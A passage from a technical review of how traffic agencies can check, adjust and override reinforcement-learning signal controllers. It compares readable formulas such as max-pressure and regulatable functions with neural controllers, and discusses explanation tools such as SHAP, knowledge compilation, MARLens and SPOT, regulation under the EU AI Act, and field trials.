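Chen and colleagues argue that an agency has to judge whether a controller's decisions meet both formal standards and reasonable expectations. The formal standards are easier to deal with. In the United States, the federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* covers when signals are necessary, what they mean and where they go. Many of its rules concern individual lights, which a network that only chooses phases doesn't control. The manual leaves the length of the yellow and all-red intervals to "engineering judgement", and many states add advice on minimum green times and on when to serve turning traffic. Engineers can put such limits around any kind of controller. Surtrac, an adaptive system already in use, takes safety constraints as one of its inputs. An agency doesn't need to read a network to know that the network can't shorten a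 yellow interval it doesn't control.

Reasonable expectations of a controller are harder to check without reading how it works. Suppose one car is waiting on a side street with an empty road beyond, so its phase has a pressure of 1, while the main road's pressure never drops below 2. Max-pressure control would keep the car waiting for as long as that lasted. An engineer can find this flaw by reading the formula, without running a test, and can add a maximum waiting time. With CoLight, the engineer would have to think of the situation, simulate it, and hope that the network treats slightly different traffic the same way.

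American agencies mostly check adaptive systems by means other than reading the controller. The Federal Highway Administration's 2012 *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* help an agency write down its needs, turn them into requirements, and plan how to test the system against those requirements. A federal regulation requires a systems engineering analysis for any intelligent transport project that uses Highway Trust Fund money.

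Many agencies check less than this. *Adaptive Signal Control* (Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 71 agencies that had bought adaptive control or were installing it. Only 37% had carried out acceptance tests and verified the requirements, and 52% had validated the system's performance. Validation was also the task they most wanted federal help with (55%). An agency that lacks the staff to run acceptance tests is unlikely to study a formula either, so a readable rule would help it mainly if a vendor or consultant read it.

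### Finding the cause of a fault

Ault and colleagues wanted an engineer to be able to explain a light change in one sentence, for instance that the green moved because more southbound vehicles had stopped and fewer eastbound ones had. They therefore require each phase's priority function g to respond to every measurement in a constant direction. For each measurement sᵢ, the slope

∂g/∂sᵢ

must either never be negative or never be positive, whatever the traffic. They call such a function "regulatable". A longer queue can't count in favour of a phase in the morning and against it in the evening, as it can in CoLight.

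Ault and colleagues assume that a regulatable function is interpretable, and the one they designed for a full intersection is long. It has 256 parameters, compared with 162 in EcoLight's network. For each of the eight possible pairs of compatible movements, the function takes six measurements of each movement and gives each measurement a weight and an exponent, which makes 24 parameters. Another eight per pair cover the time lost in changing phases. The parameters have names, however, so an engineer can trace a complaint about the northbound left turn to the 24 that concern it, which isn't possible with EcoLight's network.

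Many faults start outside the policy. Chen and colleagues note that loop detectors are accurate and fairly cheap but wear out, and that the video detectors that often replace them do worse in bad weather and at night. If a broken loop reports 12 waiting vehicles in an empty lane, max-pressure control keeps choosing that lane's phase. An engineer can find the 12 in the calculation and see on camera that the lane is empty. Under CoLight, the false count can also change the decision at a neighbouring intersection, and an engineer investigating that decision is less likely to check the broken loop.

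An engineer can check a detector against a camera without knowing anything about the policy. Surtrac's developers compared counts from detectors at the stop line with those from detectors further back, and used the differences to correct queue estimates that were too low. Readability matters more when the measurements are right and the controller still makes a bad choice, because then the engineer has to find the mistake in the policy.

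### Adjusting a controller to local policy

Agencies disagree about what signals should achieve. American agencies, for example, differ on whether trains should take priority over pedestrians, and Germany, the UK and China have rules on treating pedestrians' delay fairly compared with drivers'. Researchers have mostly designed neural signal controllers to serve cars. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 160 papers, of which three included vehicles other than private ones and one included pedestrians. An agency that installed one of these controllers would almost certainly want to change the controller's priorities.

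The agency can edit a weight in a readable formula. In Ault and colleagues' example, raising the weight on the eastbound left-turn queue by about 61% would have been just enough to change the light. That figure can be calculated exactly for that one decision, but the same weight applies to every later decision, so the engineer would need a simulation to learn how much the edit would delay westbound drivers.

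Developers would usually change a neural controller's priorities by changing the reward and retraining it. Because CoLight's results varied so much between training runs with the same reward, the agency couldn't assume that the new policy differed from the old one only in the intended way. In SCOOT, by contrast, an operator can raise the importance of a congested road without understanding the rest of the calculation. An operator mainly needs a setting with a predictable effect, and a weight in a readable formula is only one way to provide it.

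Agencies' experience supports this claim better than it supports the other four. Some of the 45 agencies surveyed for the National Academies' *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (2010) said they hadn't expanded their systems because the systems were difficult to program or very complicated to set up and fine-tune. The Federal Highway Administration reported that agencies had switched off a significant number of adaptive systems well before the end of their useful lives, in some cases because nobody had properly matched the system's objectives to the agency's.

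### Knowing when to override

Signals change too often for an operator to judge each decision. In the National Academies' survey, Greater Manchester ran 2,200 signals, all under adaptive control. At one decision per signal every ten seconds, that would be 13,200 decisions a minute. Explaining each decision would help operators review an incident, but to step in early, they need to know beforehand what kinds of traffic the controller handles badly.

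Operators already supervise systems that many of them only partly understand. When the National Academies asked users of adaptive control to rate their own knowledge of their system, 31% said they knew it very well, 38% had a good working knowledge, 24% understood it without being specialists, and 7% had a limited understanding. Respondents also said that adaptive control needs supervision by skilled engineers, but the National Academies found that users rarely get the chance to learn how to operate their systems fully. More than a quarter of the agencies had five or fewer people working on signal operations, and staff in offices that small might not read a controller's rules even if they could understand them.

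Researchers could test whether readability leads to better overrides by giving operators a simulated network in which the controller occasionally fails. They could then compare how quickly and accurately operators intervene with and without an explanation. The agency surveys provide no evidence of this kind.

In a related experiment, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson and colleagues tested how well 124 people who weren't AI experts understood a program that played a simple strategy game. One group saw which parts of the game the program was focusing on, another saw bars for the types of reward it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the group that saw neither. This is some evidence that explanations can help people supervise a learned policy, but understanding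 a game-playing program is very different from taking over a road network in time. Akula and Zhu's poor results with attention displays are another reason not to assume that every kind of explanation helps.

An operator may also want to know what would have to be different for the controller to choose differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that methods for answering this question are under-represented.

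### Answering to courts and the public

Ault and colleagues rest their case largely on agencies' liability, but they don't cite a law or a court ruling that requires interpretable controllers.

After a collision, a court would probably ask whether two conflicting streams had green at the same time and whether the yellow was long enough. The answers depend on the signal monitor and the fixed intervals, regardless of what chose the phase. The choice of phase would matter more if a driver had run a red light after an unusually long wait. Chen and colleagues cite researchers who tried to reduce this risk by discouraging long reds during training. An agency that had kept a log could replay a neural controller's decision exactly and prove what the controller did. The agency would have more trouble justifying the wait, because a judge is unlikely to accept a slightly higher Q-value as a reason.

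Traffic engineers can already assess safety without explaining individual signal decisions. They commonly review crash records, although this means waiting for crashes to happen. They also use "accident modification factors", statistical estimates of how much a change in signal timing reduces the crash rate. Chen and colleagues suggest using these factors to make controllers more interpretable, and knew of no reinforcement-learning research that had used them. An agency could use the factors to help defend its decision to install a controller, but not to explain to a resident why the light outside a school stayed red for three minutes.

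Agencies know little about what the public wants explained. Few agencies in the National Academies' survey had asked the public about adaptive signals, and those that had got supportive results about half the time. Liao and colleagues' claim about drivers is the weakest part of their case. A driver at a red light can't see SCOOT's calculations or a neural network's, so it isn't obvious why the driver would comply less with the network.

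### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will turn some of these arguments into legal duties. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. This use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, alongside the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its user, here the road authority, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions covering the system's accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and arrangements for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely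 on such systems too much.

Neither article requires a decision rule that a person can inspect in full. A supplier could argue that a neural controller complies if it comes with thorough test results, a reliable explanation tool and a switch that returns the intersection to a fixed-time plan. The Act therefore supports the claims about faults and overrides, but leaves open whether operators need a readable controller to handle faults or override it.

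It is also uncertain which signal controllers the category covers. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A network that only divides up green time, while a separate monitor blocks conflicting greens, arguably meets neither condition. But its failure could endanger pedestrians if it kept them waiting so long that they crossed on red.

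Drivers gain less from the EU AI Act than operators do. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but it excludes the category that contains road traffic, so a driver can't use it to demand the reason for a red light.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products under EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm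 Cuatrecasas.

### Why agencies switch adaptive systems off or avoid them

Adaptive systems are harder to follow than a timetable, so if operators need to follow a controller's reasoning, agencies should already have had trouble with them. Liao and colleagues note that fewer than 5% of signalised intersections in North America use adaptive control, and they partly blame the opacity of neural networks for the slow uptake of learned controllers. But the 5% includes systems like SCOOT and SCATS, whose rules people wrote, so it isn't evidence that agencies are avoiding neural networks. Adaptive control is also less rare when counted by agency. In a 2023 survey reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS at Signalized Intersections* (2025), 36% of state highway districts and 21% of local agencies with signals used it.

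The National Academies asked agencies about shutdowns of adaptive control. Of the 45 in the survey, 38 were running it and five had shut it down. One of the five had a poor detector layout and other operational problems. Another lost many of its detectors to construction work while its budget shrank and its staff moved to other jobs. A third went back to actuated control at most of its signals because of operational problems. A fourth couldn't make the system work with the signals on its freeway ramps, and the fifth saw no benefit and had hardware and software problems. None of them said they shut the system down because they couldn't understand its decisions, although "operational problems" could include behaviour that staff couldn't explain.

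Radin and colleagues' 2015 survey is larger and also covers agencies that knew of adaptive control but hadn't adopted it. Users chose from a list of problems, and non-users chose from a list of barriers to adoption.

| Problem or barrier | Users (71 agencies) | Non-users (120 agencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much extra detection or communications equipment | 32% | 23% |
| Too expensive | 25% | 43% |
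| Benefits not sufficiently demonstrated | 23% | 32% |
| Too complicated for staff to manage | 17% | 9% |
| Takes too much staff time | 15% | 17% |
| Too much training or too steep a learning curve | 13% | 8% |
| Agency lacks the expertise | not asked | 33% |
| Agency lacks the funding | not asked | 41% |

Money, equipment and doubts about the benefits mattered most. Users complained about complexity nearly twice as often as non-users, so agencies may discover the problem only after installation. However, only 11 or 12 agencies in each group made this complaint. A system can also be complicated to manage even if its rule is easy to read, for example because it has hundreds of detectors to maintain.

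The survey by Radin and colleagues had no answer option for being unable to explain or predict the system's decisions. An agency with that problem would have had to choose "other", which 27% of users and 18% of non-users did. Only 17% of the agencies contacted completed the survey, and those interested in adaptive control may have been more likely to reply.

The Federal Highway Administration attributed most early shutdowns to a lack of resources or of staff who could operate and maintain the system. It seems to have thought shutdowns were more common than a National Academies survey found. In that survey, 90–95% of the systems installed over the previous 20 years were still running, and 73% of users would have installed the same system again. A controller with a short, readable rule might suit an agency that lacks specialists, but it would still need working detectors and someone to maintain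 them.

### Learned controllers on real streets

A learned signal controller had probably already entered service when Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of none. They had searched Google Scholar, which might not list a company's street trial. Traffic Technology Today reported in 2020 that AI signal control from VivaCity, a British company, went live in Greater Manchester early that year and was running three neighbouring junctions in Salford by September. VivaCity says this product line, Smart Junctions, uses reinforcement learning.

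CiTTi Magazine's *Green means go* gives the reasons for Greater Manchester's transport authority's interest in the trial. The authority already used SCOOT, as well as MOVA, which is a British system that adjusts signals mainly at single junctions, and the trial allowed a direct comparison with both. The trial area was in one of the authority's larger SCOOT regions.

VivaCity reported in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* that its system reduced waiting by 45% compared with actuated control in a simulation of six junctions. Early results from the street showed average journey times 30% shorter on key routes while the system was in control. Results from a later pilot in Cambridge were more modest. The public body Connecting Cambridgeshire quoted VivaCity's chief executive as saying that journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a recently recalibrated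 MOVA system, and that the AI was better at detecting pedestrians and cyclists. Much of the difference may be because a well-tuned MOVA system is harder to beat than ordinary actuated control.

By then, VivaCity's trials in Greater Manchester had covered 15 junctions over four years, and the company had another trial at a junction in Peterborough. These trials are strong evidence against the prediction that agencies will refuse any signal controller they can't read, but weaker evidence about everyday operation, because a vendor has good reason to watch a trial closely and fix problems itself. It is unclear how operators supervised the junctions, whether they saw any explanation of the controller's choices, and when they could take over.

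Reinforcement learning is also used elsewhere on the road network. In November 2022, researchers put learned controllers in 100 vehicles on the I-24 freeway in Nashville to smooth traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) mentions that test and describes a deployment that sets speed limits. According to the paper, most earlier field experiments with reinforcement learning in transport involved connected and automated vehicles.

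Researchers disagree about how much of an obstacle opacity is to using reinforcement learning for signal control. In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed compliance and interpretability as one of four obstacles, alongside unreliable detectors, unreliable communications and the variety of road users. In March 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* opened with three obstacles to field use, none of which was opacity: oversimplified signal timings in research, too little testing under changing demand, and slow training in detailed simulators.

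## Explaining a neural controller after training

Some researchers would leave a neural controller unchanged and explain its decisions with a separate method. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, argued that learned controllers need such explanations before they can be used on real streets, especially at complicated junctions. Adding an explanation after training can't slow traffic down, because the network still makes every decision. Many of these methods need only the controller's inputs and outputs, so an agency could apply them even if the vendor kept the network secret.

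A few developers instead build the explanation into the network. Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) offer attention weights as explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, but these weights raise the same doubts as CoLight's.

### Shapley values

The best-known method for dividing credit among a network's inputs comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share a group's winnings fairly among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3.

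For a light change, the inputs take the place of the parties, and the winnings are the probability that the controller gives green to a particular phase. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group C of inputs without i. |C| is the size of the group, and v(C) is the probability of green given only the inputs in C. The last bracket is the change in that probability when i is added to C. The fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

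Suppose a controller gives east–west green while 11 vehicles are waiting east–west and 3 are waiting north–south. In a hypothetical record of its past decisions, it gave east–west green 40% of the time overall, 70% when 11 vehicles were waiting east–west, 80% when 3 were waiting north–south, and 100% when both were true.

| Order | Credit to the east–west queue | Credit to the north–south queue |
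|---|---|---|
| East–west first | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| North–south first | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The short north–south queue contributed more to the green than the east–west queue. The two values add up to 0.6, the full difference between the usual 40% and the 100% in this situation.

Shapley proved that his method of sharing credit is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, inputs with identical effects get identical credit, an input with no effect gets none, and if two games are combined, the credit combines in the same proportions.

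The amount of computation doubles with every extra input. Two inputs form four groups, and PressLight's 48 vehicle counts form about 281 trillion. SHAP, the method most traffic researchers use, therefore estimates Shapley values, typically by trying a sample of groups and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained a second neural network to predict the Shapley values for any state. They proved that a flexible enough network would give exact values if trained perfectly, but in practice an engineer would be relying on one network's estimates to explain another.

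### SHAP at a roundabout and a junction

Rizzo and colleagues used real traffic data to train a controller for a simulated roundabout with 11 signal phases. Signals controlled both the entries and the lanes inside the roundabout. Cumulative waiting time was 728 seconds under the learned controller, compared with 2,594 and 3,262 seconds under two fixed timetables, according to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022).

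The SHAP scores were high for detectors on busy approaches and low for detectors on quiet ones. This pattern makes sense to a traffic engineer, as do the high scores for distant detectors that Chen and colleagues noted in this study. However, the low scores don't show whether the controller would respond if a car arrived on a quiet approach. A Shapley value measures how far an input moves the controller's decision away from the average decision. A detector that nearly always reads zero is nearly always at its average reading, so its score will usually be low, however the network uses it.

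Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) applied SHAP to a deep Q-learning controller in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. Compared with fixed-time control, the controller improved travel time by 21%, waiting time by 28% and speed by 21%. According to Hickling and colleagues, SHAP showed how queue lengths influenced the controller's choices, and the researchers could see that these choices were reasonable.

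Hickling and colleagues conclude from the traffic studies that explanations which agree with human intuition confirm that a controller is behaving reasonably. This conclusion is too strong, because a misleading explanation of a bad controller could also look sensible. A harder test would alter the inputs with the highest scores and check whether the controller's choice of light changes more often than when inputs with low scores are altered by the same amount.

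### When a Shapley value misleads

The term v(C) is the weak point of the method. A neural network can't run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose values to replace them, and the result can depend on that choice.

Suppose an approach has one detector at the stop line and another further back, but the controller uses only the one at the stop line. In the records, the two detectors always agree, and they report a queue half the time. Now both report a queue and the approach gets a green. How much credit should each detector get for the green?

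One option is to average over recorded moments that match the known inputs. Either reading is then enough to predict the green, so each detector gets 0.25, including the one the controller ignores. The other option is to fill in unknown inputs at random from the records, regardless of the known inputs. The stop-line detector then gets 0.5 and the ignored detector gets 0.

An engineer checking whether a broken rear detector had affected the light would need the second answer. But that method has to run the network on combinations that never occur, such as a queue at the back and none at the stop line, and the network's response to them may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first option for this reason. They accept that users may choose differently, but stress that users must know which assumption lies behind the values to interpret them correctly.

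They also criticise earlier studies, including the papers by Rizzo and Schreiber, for often leaving unclear what the values explain. An explanation might concern the controller's choice, the results of that choice, or the controller's prediction of the results. In one of their examples, a car follows a road sign to the right, but the road to the left is equally short. The sign affects the choice but not the length of the journey. With traffic signals, a jam further down the road might lower the Q-values of both phases by 20. The jam would get a large share of the credit for either Q-value but none for the choice between the phases, because the gap between their Q-values stays the same.

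Defenders can reply that explanations don't have to rest on such assumptions. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) search for the smallest change to a state that would alter the decision, and map the surrounding states in which the decision stays the same. Their search is exact and doesn't rely on a simplified copy of the policy. They tested it on small standard problems, none involving traffic, but it should suit signal controllers because the inputs are mostly whole numbers of vehicles. Changing one or two of PressLight's 48 counts by one vehicle each gives 4,608 possible states, or fewer if some counts are zero. PressLight's network is small enough to run on all of them almost instantly.

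A counterfactual explanation might be that the light would have stayed green for north–south traffic if one more north–south vehicle had been waiting. Rerunning the network with that vehicle added confirms this, so the explanation is faithful. It also comes closer than a list of scores to answering what a driver or councillor would ask.

### Heatmaps for image inputs

Some networks take a picture of the traffic as input, and Grad-CAM can show which parts of the picture supported a decision. It works on convolutional layers, in which each filter produces a rough map of where it responded. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase in each map would raise the score of the chosen action. It then adds up the maps, weighted by these results, and displays the positive part of the sum as a heatmap over the picture.

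Some of the studies reviewed by Hickling and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps on Atari games and a swarm of robots. The review's control-system studies, including three on traffic signals, had no heatmaps because their controllers received sensor readings instead of images. IntelliLight's grid of vehicle positions would suit the method, but its network also receives queue lengths and waiting times directly, and a heatmap of the grid would leave these out. A bright patch over the left-turn lane would also not show why the vehicles there mattered.

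### Asking questions of recorded decisions

Shapley values and heatmaps start from one decision. In *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020) instead collected many decisions and built a structure that can be queried about all of them.

The researchers first trained neural controllers for a simulated intersection with four phases. Each approach had two movements, straight on and left, and they divided each movement into up to ten stretches of road, called cells. The controller's input was whether each cell contained a vehicle. They then ran each controller through 100 simulations of 90 minutes each and recorded every state and the phase the controller selected in response.

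Each record becomes a logical statement, such as "cell 1 occupied and cell 2 empty and east–west green". Joining all the statements with "or" gives one very large formula. A standard program then compiles the formula into a graph of "and" and "or" nodes, in which the branches of an "and" never share a variable and the branches of an "or" always contradict each other. These properties make it easy to count the situations that fit the formula. Every leaf is set to 1, values are multiplied at each "and" and added at each "or", and the result at the top is the count. Compiling can take a long time, but it happens only once.

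To ask a question, the user fixes some of the variables and counts again:

P(x) = count(formula with x true) / count(formula)

Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues demonstrate this with a driver who follows three rules. If the key is not in the car, the driver inserts it. If the key is in the car but drive mode is off, the driver switches to drive mode. If the key is in the car and drive mode is on, the driver drives. When the user specifies only that the key is in the car, drive mode could be on or off, so the probability of driving is 50%.

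They put similar questions to the signal controllers. One of these, Agent 7, received the seven cells nearest the intersection in each movement.

| What the user specified | North–south straight | North–south left | East–west straight | East–west left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.6% | 13.7% | 37.3% | 15.4% |
| A vehicle at the front of the eastern approach, going straight | 21.4% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 8.0% |

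A vehicle's presence made the controller more likely to choose the phase that would serve it, as it should. Users can also start from the chosen phase and ask where vehicles were likely to be. When Agent 1, which received data only from the nearest cell in each movement, chose the north–south straight phase, there were usually vehicles in the north and south straight lanes. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues concluded that the answers matched their intuition and that the tool could help with debugging.

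The percentages are easy to misread because the formula contains each distinct situation only once, however often it occurred. When the user specified a vehicle going straight on the eastern approach and empty lanes everywhere else, but left the adjacent left-turn lane unspecified, Agent 1 had a 50% likelihood of choosing each of the two east–west phases. Only two situations fit that description, one with a vehicle in the left-turn lane and one without. Agent 1 chose a different phase in each, so the 50% is a share of distinct situations, not the probability of a random choice or a share of time.

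A bigger problem is that simulations record only a tiny share of the possible states when an agent has many cells. Agent 1 has eight cells and 256 possible states, few enough to record nearly all of them. Agent 7 has 56 cells and about 72 quadrillion possible states. At one decision every ten seconds, 100 simulations yield at most 54,000 records, less than a trillionth of the total. Most of the missing states would be rare on a real road, but engineers might especially want to ask about those. The method also requires yes-or-no inputs and a controller that always responds the same way to a given state. Vehicle counts like CoLight's would first have to be divided into ranges, and Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues describe choosing the boundaries as very complex.

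### MARLens

When there are several intersections, an engineer also has to work out which one to examine. *MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool for this, intended for researchers in reinforcement learning and traffic control. The paper demonstrates the tool on a simulated two-by-two grid with no turning traffic.

Each of the four intersections in the grid has two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor uses the intersection's own queues to choose the signal phase. The critic uses data from all four intersections to estimate how good the situation is, and this estimate guides the actor's training. MARLens displays SHAP scores for each intersection's inputs and draws bands between intersections to show how many of one intersection's inputs affect another. It also shows the path through a decision tree fitted to each network and can replay any moment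 in the simulator.

Six experts tried MARLens, and one of them found two faults. In the 17th round of training, speed loss was the lowest of any round, but the reward was poor. MARLens showed that two intersections had kept east–west green throughout, even when most of the traffic was north–south. Vehicles on the east–west roads moved so freely that they lowered the average speed loss, while the north–south queues grew until they blocked the intersections.

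The second fault was in the finished controller. A few east–west vehicles were stuck at one intersection after the main flow had changed to north–south. According to the fitted tree, the actor's choice depended on the opposite east–west approach, which was empty. The expert recommended adding waiting time to the reward or limiting the length of each phase. Low SHAP scores for quiet approaches can't rule out this kind of neglect, and here a person found it by following an explanation. However, the diagnosis depends on the tree, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the trees agree with the networks.

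Another expert gave a persuasive but mistaken explanation of why a controller chose east–west when its intersection had similar queues in both directions. The tree fitted to the critic gave weight to a neighbouring intersection where east–west was green, so she concluded that the controller had chosen east–west to avoid interrupting its neighbour. But the actor makes the choice, and it receives only its own intersection's queues. The critic could have influenced this decision only by shaping the actor during training. Her account may explain why training produced such a rule, but the controller can't have been responding to the neighbouring intersection at that moment.

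The formal evaluation relied mostly on users' opinions. Six experts used the tool for about an hour, and all agreed that it was useful for understanding learned signal controllers. Several especially valued it for finding abnormal behaviour. Two were professors with over ten years' experience in signal control and reinforcement learning, three were researchers who used reinforcement learning, and one specialised in systems of cooperating programs. All six had helped set the tool's requirements, so they were likely to find that it met them. Ten traffic engineering students also completed three tasks with the tool and filled in a questionnaire, in which every statement averaged more than 5.7 out of 7. No operators took part, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether users' conclusions about the controller were correct.

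### SPOT

SHAP scores concern the traffic at one moment, but an operator deciding whether to override a controller needs to know what will happen next. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) present SPOT, which simulates the consequences of a decision and advises the operator whether to accept it. They tested it on a simulated four-way intersection where a learned controller recommends one of four phases every five seconds.

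SPOT starts with the controller's probability for each phase in the current state. Controllers like CoLight produce Q-values instead, so SPOT converts them:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(b))

In the earlier example, CoLight's Q-values were −182 for east–west and −185 for north–south. Applied to these two phases alone, the formula gives probabilities of 95% and 5%.

SPOT then draws 100 phases at random according to these probabilities. For each phase drawn at least once, it runs the simulator forward five seconds and adds the resulting state to a tree, labelled with the number of times the phase was drawn. It repeats this from each new state until the tree covers three steps, or 15 seconds. With four phases, a full tree contains 84 simulated states.

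Next, SPOT extracts two paths. The chosen path follows the most frequent phase at every step. The alternative path starts with the second most frequent phase and follows the most frequent one after that. Along each path, SPOT tracks the rewards, the controller's estimates of future reward, its confidence, and the queue and density in each lane.

SPOT then classifies how each of these quantities changes from the first step to the last. The thresholds are 20% and 60% of the controller's estimate for the current state. If that estimate is −50, a change of less than 10 counts as flat, one between 10 and 30 as small, and one above 30 as large. Gozlan and Goldman describe the same thresholds for every quantity, even though some, such as confidence, can't change by more than 1. SPOT also checks whether the quantity moved steadily or changed direction, and discards weak or ambiguous trends.

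The remaining trends each count towards one path or the other. A high total in favour of the chosen path gives the label TRUST, an intermediate total gives WATCH, and a strongly negative one gives INTERVENE. The operator sees a short paragraph containing the label, the main reasons and, for INTERVENE, the phase that SPOT prefers.

Gozlan and Goldman proved that, with enough samples, the most frequent phase in the tree will be the controller's most probable one. This guarantees that SPOT correctly identifies the controller's choice, but not the reason for it. Like any forward simulation, the tree shows a decision's likely consequences, not the prediction behind it. The consequences may matter more to someone deciding whether to override the controller.

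However, the random sampling can miss unlikely phases. A phase with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never coming up in 100 draws, and SPOT can't compare a phase that isn't in the tree. SPOT is therefore most likely to lack an alternative when the controller gives one phase nearly all the probability, including when that phase is the wrong choice.

### The blocked-lane test

To compare SPOT with SHAP, Gozlan and Goldman placed a stationary vehicle in the northbound lane for ten minutes, too far back for the detectors to register. A queue built up behind it, but the controller's inputs continued to show light traffic in that lane.

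Ten seconds after the blockage began, the controller strongly favoured keeping the current phase. The SHAP scores showed which inputs had driven this choice, and they looked normal because the inputs were normal. SPOT's label was INTERVENE, and it recommended a different phase that led to less waiting in the simulation. About four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, its label was TRUST.

SPOT didn't detect the blockage either. The lane looked clear at every point in the tree, and only the simulated consequences differed. They differed because the simulator contained the stationary vehicle. On a real street, somebody would first have to notice the vehicle and add it to the simulator. SPOT might then help to choose a phase, but the operator would already know about the problem. The comparison with SHAP is also uneven, because SPOT used a simulator that included the blockage, while SHAP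 had only the detector readings.

It isn't clear that the blockage caused the warning, because very little traffic can queue in ten seconds and Gozlan and Goldman show no labels for the same traffic without the blockage. If INTERVENE also appears regularly in normal conditions, operators will learn to ignore it. Gozlan and Goldman present two decisions from one scenario, and don't report whether following the advice would have reduced delay over the whole ten minutes. They plan user studies to test whether the explanations help people make better decisions. Speed will be an issue in those studies, since a controller that acts every five seconds would generate 720 paragraphs an hour at a single intersection.

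### From single decisions to the whole rule

Critics also object that post-hoc explanation covers one decision at a time, but defenders can combine explanations of many decisions. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a controller of industrial air compressors. It averages SHAP scores over many states, plots each input's score against its value, and follows the scores through a sequence of decisions. A traffic engineer could use the same plots to see whether a longer queue generally makes the controller favour the phase that serves it.

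Averaging SHAP scores can hide the behaviour an engineer is looking for. Suppose a queue adds 0.2 to the probability of green in light traffic and subtracts 0.2 in heavy traffic. If each condition occurs half the time, the average score is zero. Averaging the sizes and ignoring the signs gives 0.2, which shows that the queue matters but not that its effect reverses. A plot of the individual scores would show two separate bands, but the engineer would still have to work out that traffic volume separated them. With many interacting inputs, this becomes guesswork. Hickling and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving car in which SHAP helped to analyse behaviour but gave less insight into the overall policy than a decision tree fitted to the network.

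Even thousands of accurate explanations of individual decisions don't reveal the complete rule, so an engineer can't deduce from them what the controller will do in a state nobody has examined. The best defense of these explanations is that many tasks don't require the complete rule. To investigate a complaint about a three-minute red light, an engineer can replay the logged decision and search for the smallest change that would have ended the wait. Approving a controller before it goes live is different, because the engineer doesn't yet know which decisions will cause complaints. The experts who used MARLens, for example, found the stranded vehicles only because the problem had already occurred in simulation.

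## Training a simple policy to copy a neural one

In distillation, a neural network called the teacher learns to control traffic in simulation, and a simpler policy learns to copy its choices. The simpler policy then controls the signal in place of the network. Engineers can read the actual rule that controls the signal, whereas a post-hoc explanation leaves the network in control and could describe it incorrectly.

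*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the usual reason for training a network and then discarding it, which is that networks do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better rules. If that is true of traffic signals, there may be a good simple rule that direct training fails to find, and a network can supply examples from which to learn it.

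### Ault and colleagues' formula

The regulatable functions that Ault and colleagues proposed for this job respond to each measurement in a constant direction. The score for a phase is

g = [ Σ (wᵢ·sᵢ)^pᵢ ] · [ Σⱼ (w′ⱼ·fⱼ)^p′ⱼ ]

The first sum runs over six measurements sᵢ for each of the phase's two movements: stopped vehicles, approaching vehicles, total stopped time, average stopped time, stopped vehicles per lane, and the average speed of approaching vehicles. Each measurement has its own weight w and exponent p. The second sum accounts for the time lost when the light changes. Its four flags f stand for a full all-red interval, a partial one, a shorter one, and none. Only one flag is 1 at a time, so the second bracket reduces to a single multiplier.

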